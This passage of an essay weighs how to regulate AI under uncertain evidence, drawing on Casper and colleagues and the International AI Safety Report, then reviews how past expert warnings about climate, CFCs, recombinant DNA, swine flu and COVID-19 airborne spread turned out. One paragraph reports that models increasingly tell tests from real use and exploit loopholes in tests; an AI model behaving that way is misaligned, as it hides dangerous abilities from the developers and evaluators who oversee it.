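The most useful idea from Casper and colleagues is a distinction between rules about what developers may do with AI and rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is what they call *substantive* regulation, and requiring printed nutrition facts is *process* regulation. Poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules, including a register of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments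 and prompt reports of serious incidents.

Some opponents fear that these rules would burden companies and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers had already promised to take some of the most demanding steps on the list. They add that if the new information persuaded lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy would be working as intended. The rules would still impose some burden, especially on a small company that crosses a reporting threshold by accident, but it would be small compared with the burden of a product ban.

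Casper and colleagues argue convincingly against anyone who cites missing evidence as a reason to have no rules at all. Their argument is weaker against the people they criticise by name, because Narayanan and Kapoor, and Bommasani and colleagues, support many of the same reporting measures. The two sides still disagree about whether governments should restrict AI before those measures have produced much evidence.

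### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also discussed the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and acting too late. It warned that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm. Sceptics contributed to the 2026 edition, which also discussed the dilemma. Kapoor, Bommasani and Casper were in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although the report doesn't necessarily represent any one contributor's views.

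The 2025 edition describes two ways to make the dilemma less severe. Companies and governments can wait for specific evidence of danger but agree in advance on the measures that will take effect if it appears. Or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so that a lack of evidence delays the release rather than safety measures.

A plan to act later works only if the warning sign comes before the harm and somebody notices it. In the earlier example, the precaution costs 40 and the threat has a 10 percent chance of being real. Assuming action after a warning worked as well as action now, waiting would be better only if a real threat had more than about a 53 percent chance of producing a warning sign in time.

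Some of the evidence about AI risk is becoming harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most efforts to manage the risks remained voluntary. Anyone who wants to wait for better evidence therefore has a strong reason to support better tests and compulsory reporting, because waiting gains much less if the evidence isn't going to arrive.

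### Does refusing to use a probability avoid assuming one?

Suppose officials say the chance of catastrophe is unknowable and turn down the precaution that costs 40. They have made the same choice as someone who weighs expected losses and puts the chance below 5 percent. If they turn down an equally effective precaution that costs 400, their choice matches that of someone who puts it below 50 percent. People can therefore reject very expensive measures without assuming much about the risk, but they need to be more confident that the risk is low to reject cheap ones.

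Officials can often decide without an exact probability. If they consider anything from 0.1 to 10 percent defensible, they can reject a measure that is worthwhile only above 50 percent and accept one that is worthwhile above 0.05 percent. They need a more reliable number only when a measure's threshold falls inside their range. They can justify "no regret" policies without any probability. A better warning system that costs 40 and brings 50 in ordinary benefits is worth having even if AI never threatens anyone.

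Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the rest of the calculation is just as uncertain, because restrictions on AI might increase the danger. If a restriction were equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, no probability of catastrophe would justify it. They go further and say restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their 2024 essay asked how they could be confident of that if the whole subject is so uncertain. The same reader thought that if a good policy has to help when the risk is negligible, it should also have to help when the risk is high.

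They have arguments for their claim, such as the danger of relying on a few companies, but no reference class or tested theory for it. They also advise governments to cautiously promote open models, though they acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That advice makes sense only if they think such an AI is fairly unlikely, or far enough away to leave time to change course. They avoid stating a probability, but their advice depends on a rough one.

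The best defence of waiting is the principle that whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify it. This principle concerns fairness rather than the size of the risk, and it is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a reporting rule. It is less decisive when inaction also imposes something on people. If a company's AI might endanger millions of people without their consent, they too can ask for a justification that reasonable people would accept.

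The case for delaying measures is therefore strong when they are expensive, hard to reverse and worthwhile only if the risk has a probability that nobody can support. It is weak for cheap precautions, and weaker still for measures that produce evidence.

### The questions that divide the four views

Much of the disagreement between people who defer, ask how experts came to agree, act on the stakes or wait depends on four questions:

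- How reliable has early expert agreement been? If experts who agreed before there was direct evidence usually turned out to be right, laypeople have more reason to defer to the next such group. If they were often wrong, it makes more sense to check how they reached agreement, or to hold back expensive measures.
- Do AI experts agree, and on what? Nobody can defer to a consensus that doesn't exist. Narayanan and Kapoor think one on AI's risks is unlikely, because the rival camps start from such different views of the world. People who act on the stakes can manage with less agreement.
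- Does AI resemble climate? Climate scientists had a known physical mechanism long before they could detect the warming. If the case for AI catastrophe has comparable support, the lack of direct evidence matters less. How quickly the harm would arrive, and whether late action would still work, matter just as much to anyone deciding whether to wait.
- Whose judgment does motive distort? Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already fear AI produce many of the high estimates, while Casper and colleagues suspect that industry money and culture hide evidence of harm. Both could be right, and a layperson would then have to work out which distortion is larger.

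## What climate scientists agreed on before the warming was detected

Climate science is one test of how reliable early expert agreement is, provided we separate what scientists accepted at each date from what they learned later. Scientists first estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but they didn't agree until 1995 that they could see a human influence in the climate record.

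### Early estimates

In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6 °C. At the time, this was one scientist's calculation. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) reports that he thought people would have to burn fossil fuels for 3,000 years to double the carbon dioxide.

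In 1938 the English engineer Guy Callendar collected temperature records from weather stations and argued that people had already begun to warm the climate. Leading meteorologists doubted him, and he expected the warming to do more good than harm. *The Modern Temperature Trend* (Weart, 2018) describes how weather experts found in the 1960s that the world had been cooling for a couple of decades. The cooling weakened Callendar's evidence, and a reader who judged him by temperatures alone would have lost faith in him, even though he was right that carbon dioxide warms the planet.

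Measurements of carbon dioxide were more convincing. Charles David Keeling had tracked the gas in Hawaii and Antarctica since 1957, and by 1965 his data showed a clear rise. That year a panel of President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned that emissions could cause "measurable and perhaps marked" climate change by 2000. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2015) points out that the panel couldn't say how much warming to expect, and wanted better models and faster computers before trying to.

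### Did scientists expect cooling in the 1970s?

Climate papers from 1965 to 1979 pointed to warming more often than to cooling, although people who distrust the consensus on warming often say that climate scientists in the 1970s were predicting an ice age. Peterson and colleagues tested this claim by searching for papers from that period that dealt with climate over the coming decades or century. They found 44 that pointed to warming, 7 to cooling and 20 that were neutral, some because the researchers thought nobody knew enough to make a prediction. By the end of 1983, other researchers had cited the warming papers 2,043 times and the cooling papers 325 times.

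The count shows that there was no consensus on cooling, but not that there was already one on warming. Of the 28 papers published up to 1974, 13 pointed to warming, 10 were neutral and 5 pointed to cooling. Of the 43 published from 1975 on, 31 pointed to warming, 10 were neutral and 2 pointed to cooling. Many authors in the warming group made no forecast and only calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Peterson and colleagues counted their papers as warming because scientists generally accepted that carbon dioxide was increasing.

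Scientists were trying to work out whether carbon dioxide, which traps heat, mattered more than industrial dust and haze, which can cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that quadrupling the haze might trigger an ice age. Critics found mistakes, and by 1975 Schneider had helped show that the paper exaggerated the cooling and understated the warming. James Hansen's group at NASA then tested a model on the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali, and the model reproduced the brief cooling that followed. By 1978 the group had concluded that greenhouse gases now had the larger effect.

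A newspaper reader could easily have missed all this. In 1975 *Newsweek* published "The cooling world", and the *New York Times* ran one headline suggesting that major cooling might be ahead and another reporting a warming trend. In a 1977 survey, 24 eminent climatologists tended to expect slight warming. A layperson in 1975 could reasonably have suspended judgment even about whether the climate would warm or cool, but that was much harder to justify by the end of 1979.

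### The Charney report

In July 1979, Charney and eight other scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to check the existing research. They assumed that carbon dioxide would double and asked how much the planet would eventually warm.

Charney's group first estimated how much extra heat a doubling of carbon dioxide would add. They arrived at about 4 watts per square metre, which they believed was accurate to within 25 percent. Another team had recently calculated 6 to 8 watts, and Charney's group rejected that result as much too high, which shows they were willing to correct an alarming number.

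The planet warms until it sheds as much heat as it gains. If nothing else changed, it would shed about 4 more watts for each degree of warming, so a gain of 4 watts would warm it by 1 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat. This reduces the extra heat shed per degree to about 2 watts and raises the warming to 2 °C. Melting snow and ice also expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. With this effect included, the group estimated 1.7 watts per degree, or a warming of about 2.4 °C.

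They thought the figure of 1.7 watts per degree could be wrong by 0.8 in either direction. At 2.5 watts per degree the warming would be 1.6 °C, and at 0.9 it would be about 4.4 °C. Lowering the figure by 0.8 therefore increases the estimated warming by much more than raising it by 0.8 reduces it. This is one reason climate scientists have found it hard to rule out the extreme warming that worried Weitzman.

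For their main estimate, Charney and colleagues used five runs of three-dimensional climate models, three from Syukuro Manabe's group and two from Hansen's. The warming in these runs ranged from about 2 to 3.9 °C. Charney's group thought Manabe's models probably understated some of the effects that amplify warming, and that Hansen's overstated them. They took 2 °C from Manabe's models as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's runs as an upper bound. To allow for other errors, they subtracted 0.5 °C from the lower bound and added 1 °C to the upper bound, which gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C as the most probable value. They called the bounds "at best informed guesses".

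The evidence was fairly varied, since the two groups had built their models independently and simpler calculations gave similar answers. But only one of the five runs had been published, and both groups left out the heat that ocean currents carry and represented clouds crudely. If clouds cancelled most of the warming in a way neither group had thought of, both would have missed it, so their agreement was weak evidence against that possibility. Charney's group looked for effects that could reduce the warming to almost nothing and found none.

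Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." He worried that the oceans would delay the visible warming. Suomi didn't recommend any measures, although Peterson and colleagues describe the report as advocating urgent action. The group couldn't say when carbon dioxide would double. They expected it to double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing by 4 percent a year, but not until well into the twenty-second century if fuel use stopped growing.

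### How scientists detect warming

Suppose a man weighs himself every morning. His weight varies by up to a kilogram from day to day, and he is also gaining 100 grams a week. After two weeks he can't distinguish the gain from the daily variation. After six months he has gained 2.6 kilograms, which is more than daily variation could produce. He has now detected a gain, but he still has to find out what caused it.

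*Detection* in climate science means showing that an observed change is larger than natural variability would produce. Finding the cause is a separate step, called *attribution*, in which scientists look for a pattern that one cause would produce and others wouldn't. For example, greenhouse gases should warm the air near the ground and cool the stratosphere, high above it, whereas a brighter sun should warm both.

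In 1981 Hansen and six colleagues predicted in *Science* that the warming from carbon dioxide would stand out from natural variability by the end of the century. If no such warming had appeared by 2000, the public would have had good reason to doubt the theory. In a news story that Grist later reprinted, a journalist described the study's weak points, including that the model might be seriously flawed if volcanic dust hadn't caused the recent cooling.

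### From Hansen's testimony to "unequivocal"

Hansen (1988) told a US Senate committee on 23 June 1988, in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, that the world was about 0.4 °C warmer than its 1950 to 1980 average. He put the probability of a chance warming that large at about 1 percent, and said he was 99 percent confident that the warming trend was real. He separately attributed the warming to greenhouse gases because it was about as large as his models predicted and partly followed the expected pattern, though he said this pattern was "at best just beginning to emerge".

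Many people thought Hansen had made a stronger claim. A Press Herald report from the time said he saw only a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases. But his 99 percent was about the trend rather than its cause. Even for the trend it was too simple, because confidence should also depend on how likely a trend seemed beforehand. Suppose a real trend would have produced that much warming half the time, and chance alone would have done so 1 percent of the time. Someone who already thought a trend was 50 percent likely should then become 98 percent confident, but someone who started at 10 percent should reach only about 85 percent.

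Other climate scientists thought Hansen had claimed too much certainty, according to ThePrint's *There was a warning about climate change in 1988. It was right*. Schneider told a House subcommittee in May 1989 that clear detection would take another decade or two (*Global Warming*). He thought the well-tested physics of greenhouse gases was a stronger reason for concern than the recent temperatures, and the strongest overall.

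The first IPCC report, in 1990, was also more cautious than Hansen. The authors of the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* sorted their claims by how sure they were:

- They were certain that emissions were increasing the greenhouse gases in the air and that this would warm the Earth's surface.
- They calculated with confidence that stabilising carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require immediate cuts of more than 60 percent.
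- They predicted from models that the world would warm by about 0.3 °C per decade if governments did little or nothing.
- In their judgment, the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 °C in the past century, which natural variability could largely explain.

They added that natural variability might instead have hidden an even larger human effect. They thought unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more, and warned that by then the world would be committed to considerably more warming. The public could also learn this from a column in which the environmental writer Donella Meadows restated the report's main findings.

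The "commitment" is the warming that past emissions have made inevitable, part of which the oceans delay. The IPCC calculated that if doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 °C, about 80 percent of the committed warming would have appeared at any given time. If doubling would eventually cause 4.5 °C of warming, only about half would have appeared. Modest warming by 1990 was therefore less reassuring than it looked, because if the climate was more sensitive to carbon dioxide, a larger share of the warming was still to come.

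Hansen and the IPCC had much the same temperature data but disagreed about how much of the warming natural variability could explain. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, argues that Hansen was right to say he had detected greenhouse warming. One of its founders, Gavin Schmidt, runs the institute that Hansen used to direct. Later warming supports Hansen's conclusion but doesn't prove that the evidence in 1988 justified his confidence. A layperson who wanted to know what climate scientists agreed on at the time would have learned more from the IPCC than from Hansen.

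By 1995 the IPCC had moved closer to Hansen. Its *Summary for Policymakers* said that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Scientists now had studies comparing the pattern of warming with model predictions, and they could allow for the cooling effect of industrial haze. But the summary also said that the signal was still emerging from natural variability, which limited their ability to measure the human influence.

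The IPCC later became more confident that people had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. It called this likely in 2001, very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013. In August 2021 the IPCC wrote that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. According to the Malay Mail (2022), the IPCC also called the evidence of harm to people and the planet unequivocal in its February 2022 report on impacts.

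### How the early projections turned out

Detection confirmed that the planet was warming, as early models had predicted, and those models had also predicted how fast. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming observed afterwards. Ten matched it within the margin of error, four showed too much warming and three too little.

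A model can represent the climate well and still give a wrong forecast if people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. The team therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra heating. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations. Exxon's scientists were privately making broadly similar projections.

In Hansen's 1988 projections, the scenario he considered most plausible showed about 54 percent more warming than occurred. Much of the error came from his assumptions about emissions, which made the extra heating grow 27 percent faster than it did. His model may also have been too sensitive. It warmed by 4.2 °C when carbon dioxide doubled, and RealClimate suggests that a sensitivity of about 3.6 °C would probably have matched the observed warming better.

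In 1990 the IPCC expected about 1 °C of further warming by 2025 if emissions went unchecked. The world warmed by roughly three quarters of a degree. The IPCC had the direction and rough size right, but its central estimate was too high.

Getting 14 out of 17 right is less impressive than it sounds, because the projections aren't independent tests. Hansen's 1988 paper supplied three of them, and other modellers shared methods. Some projections from the 1970s succeeded partly because two errors cancelled out: the modellers ignored the delay caused by the oceans, which made their models warm too fast, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them warm too slowly. Schmidt is one of the study's four authors, and his institute's models were among those tested. Still, Hausfather and colleagues published their data and code, so others can check the comparison. Several of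 the projections also date from a time when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades, so the modellers couldn't have just extended a recent trend.

### How researchers measured the consensus

The best-known attempts to measure the consensus came after the IPCC had announced a discernible human influence. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003 that contained the phrase "global climate change". She judged that 75 percent explicitly or implicitly accepted the consensus view, 25 percent took no position because they dealt with methods or ancient climates, and none rejected it. Critics objected that she had counted authors who studied the effects of warming, or ways to limit it, as accepting its cause even when they didn't say so.

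Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to complete a short survey for *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), and 3,146 did. Of these, 82 percent said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among climate specialists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 said so, which is the 97 percent that Anderson found in her search.

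Sampling error alone could put the true share of such specialists anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent, so agreement was very high even though sceptics complained that 77 people was a tiny sample. A more serious problem is that the question used the word "significant", so someone who blamed people for a quarter of the warming could have answered yes. But agreement did rise with expertise. Only 47 percent of economic geologists, who study deposits such as ores and oil, gave the same answer.

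In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. About two thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of the rest, 97.1 percent endorsed the view that humans are causing it, the figure Dellsén used in his argument about dissent. The raters were volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, so they may have been biased. As a check, Cook's team asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. About 1,200 replied, and by their ratings, 97.2 percent of the papers that took a position endorsed the consensus.

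Critics pointed out that only 64 abstracts, about 0.5 percent of the total, explicitly said humans had caused more than half of the warming. But few scientists state such a figure in an abstract, and only nine abstracts explicitly put the human share below half. The economist Richard Tol criticised the sampling and the ratings, but said he had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported the view that humans were causing the warming.

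*Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature* (2021), by Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry, repeated the exercise for papers published from 2012 to 2020. It found four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000. Its headline figure generously counts papers that took no position as part of the consensus, but of the about 900 that did take a position, more than 99 percent endorsed human-caused warming.

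About three quarters of the endorsements in Cook's study were implicit. A biologist who studies how warming affects birds may accept its cause because climatologists do. Her paper then adds no evidence that they are right, and counting more papers like hers wouldn't fix this. The survey of specialists is much smaller, but it is better evidence of what the best-qualified people think. None of the four studies measures how widely scientists agreed before they detected the warming.

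### What remained in dispute

According to Schneider, virtually all atmospheric scientists accepted the physics of the greenhouse effect by 1989, but they disagreed about how much warming to expect. Assessments allowed for 1 to 10 °C by the end of the twenty-first century because both future emissions and the climate's response were uncertain. Schneider doubted that reliable regional forecasts would be available within 20 years.

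Schneider saw the least agreement on whether to act immediately, which he called a value judgment that science couldn't settle. He favoured action, as insurance against a catastrophic loss. He also thought several degrees of warming within 50 years was more likely than not. Over the next 35 years the world warmed by less than 1 °C, so his personal estimate now looks much too high. Readers needed to separate his account of his field's views from his own predictions.

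The media often blurred this distinction. Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist whom Charney's group had consulted in 1979, later became a leading critic of the consensus. In a 1992 article reposted in *Global Warming* (Nelson, 2007), he complained that by early 1989 the popular media were declaring that "all scientists" agreed warming was real and potentially catastrophic. He was right that scientists hadn't agreed on that much, but they did agree on the greenhouse physics, and his complaint was no reason to doubt that narrower agreement.

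Scientists were slow to settle how much the planet would warm. In 2013 the IPCC's likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was still 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same as Charney's in 1979. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C, the same as that of Charney's group. People still disagree about how much harm each degree will do, how to value losses to future generations and which policies are worth their cost.

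### What the early agreement deserved

By the end of 1979, an informed layperson had good reason to believe that continued emissions would warm the planet, and to take seriously the estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm it by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Physicists had measured the gas and tested their calculations of how much heat it traps. A group made up mostly of outsiders had checked the research, corrected one alarming figure and listed the main weaknesses. The layperson had much less reason to be confident about when the warming would become obvious, which regions would suffer or how much to spend on preventing it.

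She also had a strong reason not to wait for detection before acting, because Charney's group had warned that the evidence might come too late. Waiting would have made sense if she expected scientists to narrow the range soon, and nobody in 1979 could have known that this would take four decades. The agreement therefore justified more research and cheap ways of limiting emissions straight away. To justify expensive cuts, she would also have needed estimates of the damage and the cost of delay, which the agreement didn't cover.

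People cite climate science as an example of early expert agreement partly because the scientists were right about warming, so this one case doesn't show how often such agreement is right. Someone who looked only at doctors' past agreement that stomach acid caused ulcers would conclude that early agreement can't be trusted. To estimate how far to trust it, we would have to choose past warnings without regard to how they turned out.

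## How other expert warnings turned out

Nobody has a complete list of past expert warnings, but four cases show some of the ways they can turn out. Chemists were right that certain gases threatened the ozone layer. Biologists who worried about genetic engineering later decided that most of their fears had been excessive. In 1976, US health officials vaccinated about 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. In 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) wrongly denied that COVID-19 was airborne.

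### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that companies used in spray cans and refrigerators because they don't burn and hardly react with anything. The British scientist James Lovelock, who found them in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, thought they posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Nothing near the ground destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and further reactions free the chlorine to do it again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

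Chemists could measure these reactions in the laboratory, and balloon flights in 1975 found that CFCs thinned out with height much as the theory predicted, but nobody had detected any loss of ozone. The US National Academy of Sciences hurriedly set up a five-member panel in 1974 to judge how urgent the problem was, but Rowland was a member, so the panel was hardly independent. A fuller Academy report in 1976 concluded that the evidence strongly supported the theory. According to History of Information, scientists calculated that if CFC production grew by 10 percent a year until 1990 and then levelled off, the world would lose 5 to 7 percent of its ozone by 1995 and 30 to 50 percent by 2050.

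In 1978 the United States, Canada and Norway banned CFCs in spray cans. The US ban exempted some products, including inhaled medicines. According to EBSCO, the heads of the three agencies responsible praised the ban for sparing consumers any hardship. Manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigerators and foam.

As chemists remeasured the reactions, the Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Anyone following these reports could reasonably have suspected that the first warnings were exaggerated. But in May 1985 three British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station each October had fallen by about 40 percent since the mid-1970s. The models had missed this "ozone hole" because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds.

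The Antarctic ozone hole was direct evidence of ozone loss but not of its cause, and some scientists blamed winds or the sun. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. During those same weeks, researchers sent aircraft into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, was abundant. After those results, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in the 2060s.

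The US Department of Energy credits Molina and Rowland's work with leading to the first restrictions on CFCs, and says the international treaty came after the discovery of the ozone hole. Early agreement among experts was enough for a few countries to adopt a cheap measure. Governments waited to adopt the more expensive treaty until they could see the harm, but they acted before they were sure of its cause.

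### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. One planned experiment would have put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do.

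The scientists agreed only that nobody could yet rule out harm. They had no direct evidence of it and did not agree that it was likely. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now wanted the experiments to resume without strict rules. Most of the others voted to resume nearly all of them with precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these proposals into rules for the research it funded.

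NIH researchers then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979. Laboratories around the world have used the technique for decades, and companies have used it to make human insulin, without any known outbreak of disease.

The biologists were asking to halt their own work, so ambition is a poor explanation for their warning. But they had an interest in writing the rules before politicians wrote stricter ones, and critics complain that the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The precautions delayed some research by a few years, which was a small loss compared with the benefit of finding out whether the danger was real, and the scientists had made the precautions easy to revise.

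### Swine flu

In January 1976 a new influenza virus infected up to 500 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry commissioned by the US health secretary, reconstructs what happened next.

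In 1976, leading experts believed that a pandemic follows whenever the proteins on a flu virus's surface change sharply. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne also thought pandemics came every 11 years. Both beliefs were based on a handful of past pandemics. By March, investigators had looked for the new swine flu virus across the United States and abroad and had found no human outbreak beyond Fort Dix.

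On 10 March 1976, a committee advising the Center for Disease Control (CDC) met to discuss vaccines. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent, but they didn't compare their figures. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, completed a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". Two days after that, Health Secretary David Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", treating as certain a pandemic that most of the committee apparently thought unlikely.

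On 24 March, President Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the creators of the two polio vaccines, and asked for a show of hands on whether to vaccinate the whole country. All of them voted in favour. Ford waited only briefly in the Oval Office in case anyone had private doubts, then announced the programme. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was clearly real.

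Russell Alexander, a member of the CDC's committee, wanted officials to consider making and storing the vaccine. He asked what evidence would persuade them to do that, and nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected the idea because air travel could spread the virus faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. A new monitoring system then detected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. It affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December, and by then the virus had not reappeared anywhere in the world.

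The experts' private estimates may have been good, since an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen. Those estimates could also have justified acting. The 1968 pandemic cost the country about $3.9 billion. If the $135 million campaign could have prevented half of such a loss, it would have been better than doing nothing as long as the probability of a similar pandemic was above about 7 percent. Lawsuits and compensation later nearly doubled the campaign's cost.

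Besides vaccinating everyone or doing nothing, officials could have bought the vaccine and stored it. About $100 million of the planned budget was for the vaccine itself, so storing it would have saved little money, but it would have spared healthy people the side effects. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg describe a committee member who thought public health would suffer only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. He left out any harm the vaccine might do, which matters a great deal when a pandemic is the less likely outcome.

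In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the campaign they ran, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They also say the CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918. But Sencer cited the 1918 pandemic and its 450,000 American deaths in the second item on his memo's list of facts.

### Denying that COVID-19 was airborne

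On 11 February 2020 the WHO's director-general told reporters that the new coronavirus was airborne, but soon took it back. He said he had used "the military word" and meant that the virus spread through droplets. According to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, specialists in biological weapons treat an unknown respiratory germ as airborne until firm evidence shows that it isn't. The WHO took the opposite approach with the public, tweeting on 28 March that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne".

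Droplets from coughs and sneezes are heavy and soon fall, so people can avoid most of them by keeping a metre or two apart and washing their hands. Smaller particles, called aerosols, can float across a room and build up in stale air, so ventilation and well-fitting masks matter much more.

The main US, European and English health agencies shared the WHO's view. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, they assumed that droplets were the main route of transmission without looking for proof, and dismissed scientists who disagreed. Soon after a choir performed Bach's *St John Passion* in Amsterdam that March, 102 of its 130 members developed symptoms, which is very hard to explain by droplets alone.

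*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* traces the agencies' confidence to a mistake that entered public health more than a century ago and became dogma. The agencies also drew the line between droplets and aerosols at 5 or 10 thousandths of a millimetre. *How did we get here* points out that this cut-off doesn't match the physics of exhaled air, which can carry larger particles further than the agencies assumed. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO gradually changed its advice, but it didn't plainly call the virus airborne on its website until December 2021.

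Researchers who had argued for airborne spread wrote much of this history, so it may be unfair to the officials, who were also trying to protect scarce masks for health workers. The shortage could be a good reason to ration masks, but it wasn't evidence about how the virus spread. The officials also demanded much stronger evidence for aerosol spread than for droplet spread. They could have said, given the evidence available in March 2020, that airborne spread was possible and that they didn't know how common it was.

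A layperson who deferred to the official experts would have been wrong and would have struggled to see why. The agencies knew about infection control, while many of their critics were engineers and physicists who studied how particles move through air. She would have needed to realise that the question was partly in the critics' field.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Someone who wants a larger sample can turn to a review that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the climate scientist.) They accepted only four as genuine false alarms, and concluded that "fear of false positives is misplaced". Their full list breaks down as follows:

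| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Remedy had its own risks | 6 | Removing nitrites from cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu campaign |

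This result depends heavily on definitions. Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false alarm only if a government regulated the activity and scientists later had "high confidence" that it didn't pose the suspected risk. The first condition makes sense in a study of regulation, but it excludes some warnings that were simply wrong. For example, large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, but the case doesn't count, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. (They were right to, so it isn't an example of experts agreeing on a false warning either.)

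The second condition puts many cases in the undecided group, because it is hard to prove that something is harmless. Of the 64 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as real, false or undecided, 4 (6 percent) would be false alarms if every undecided risk turned out to be real, and 36 (56 percent) would be if none did.

Even the risks the study classed as real are open to dispute. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) complained that an earlier version of the study called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The risks classed as real also include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe in normal amounts.

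Hansen and Tickner's sympathies are fairly clear, since they suggest that some industries complain of over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. *More or less precaution?*, a European Environment Agency chapter in the same volume, attributes strong opposition to the precautionary principle to "vested interests". Cambridge Network carried a hostile response from the Scientific Alliance, a British group that often opposed environmental rules. The group fairly objected that the authors used their own judgment to decide what counted as high confidence. But it also wrongly accused them of leaving the MMR question open.

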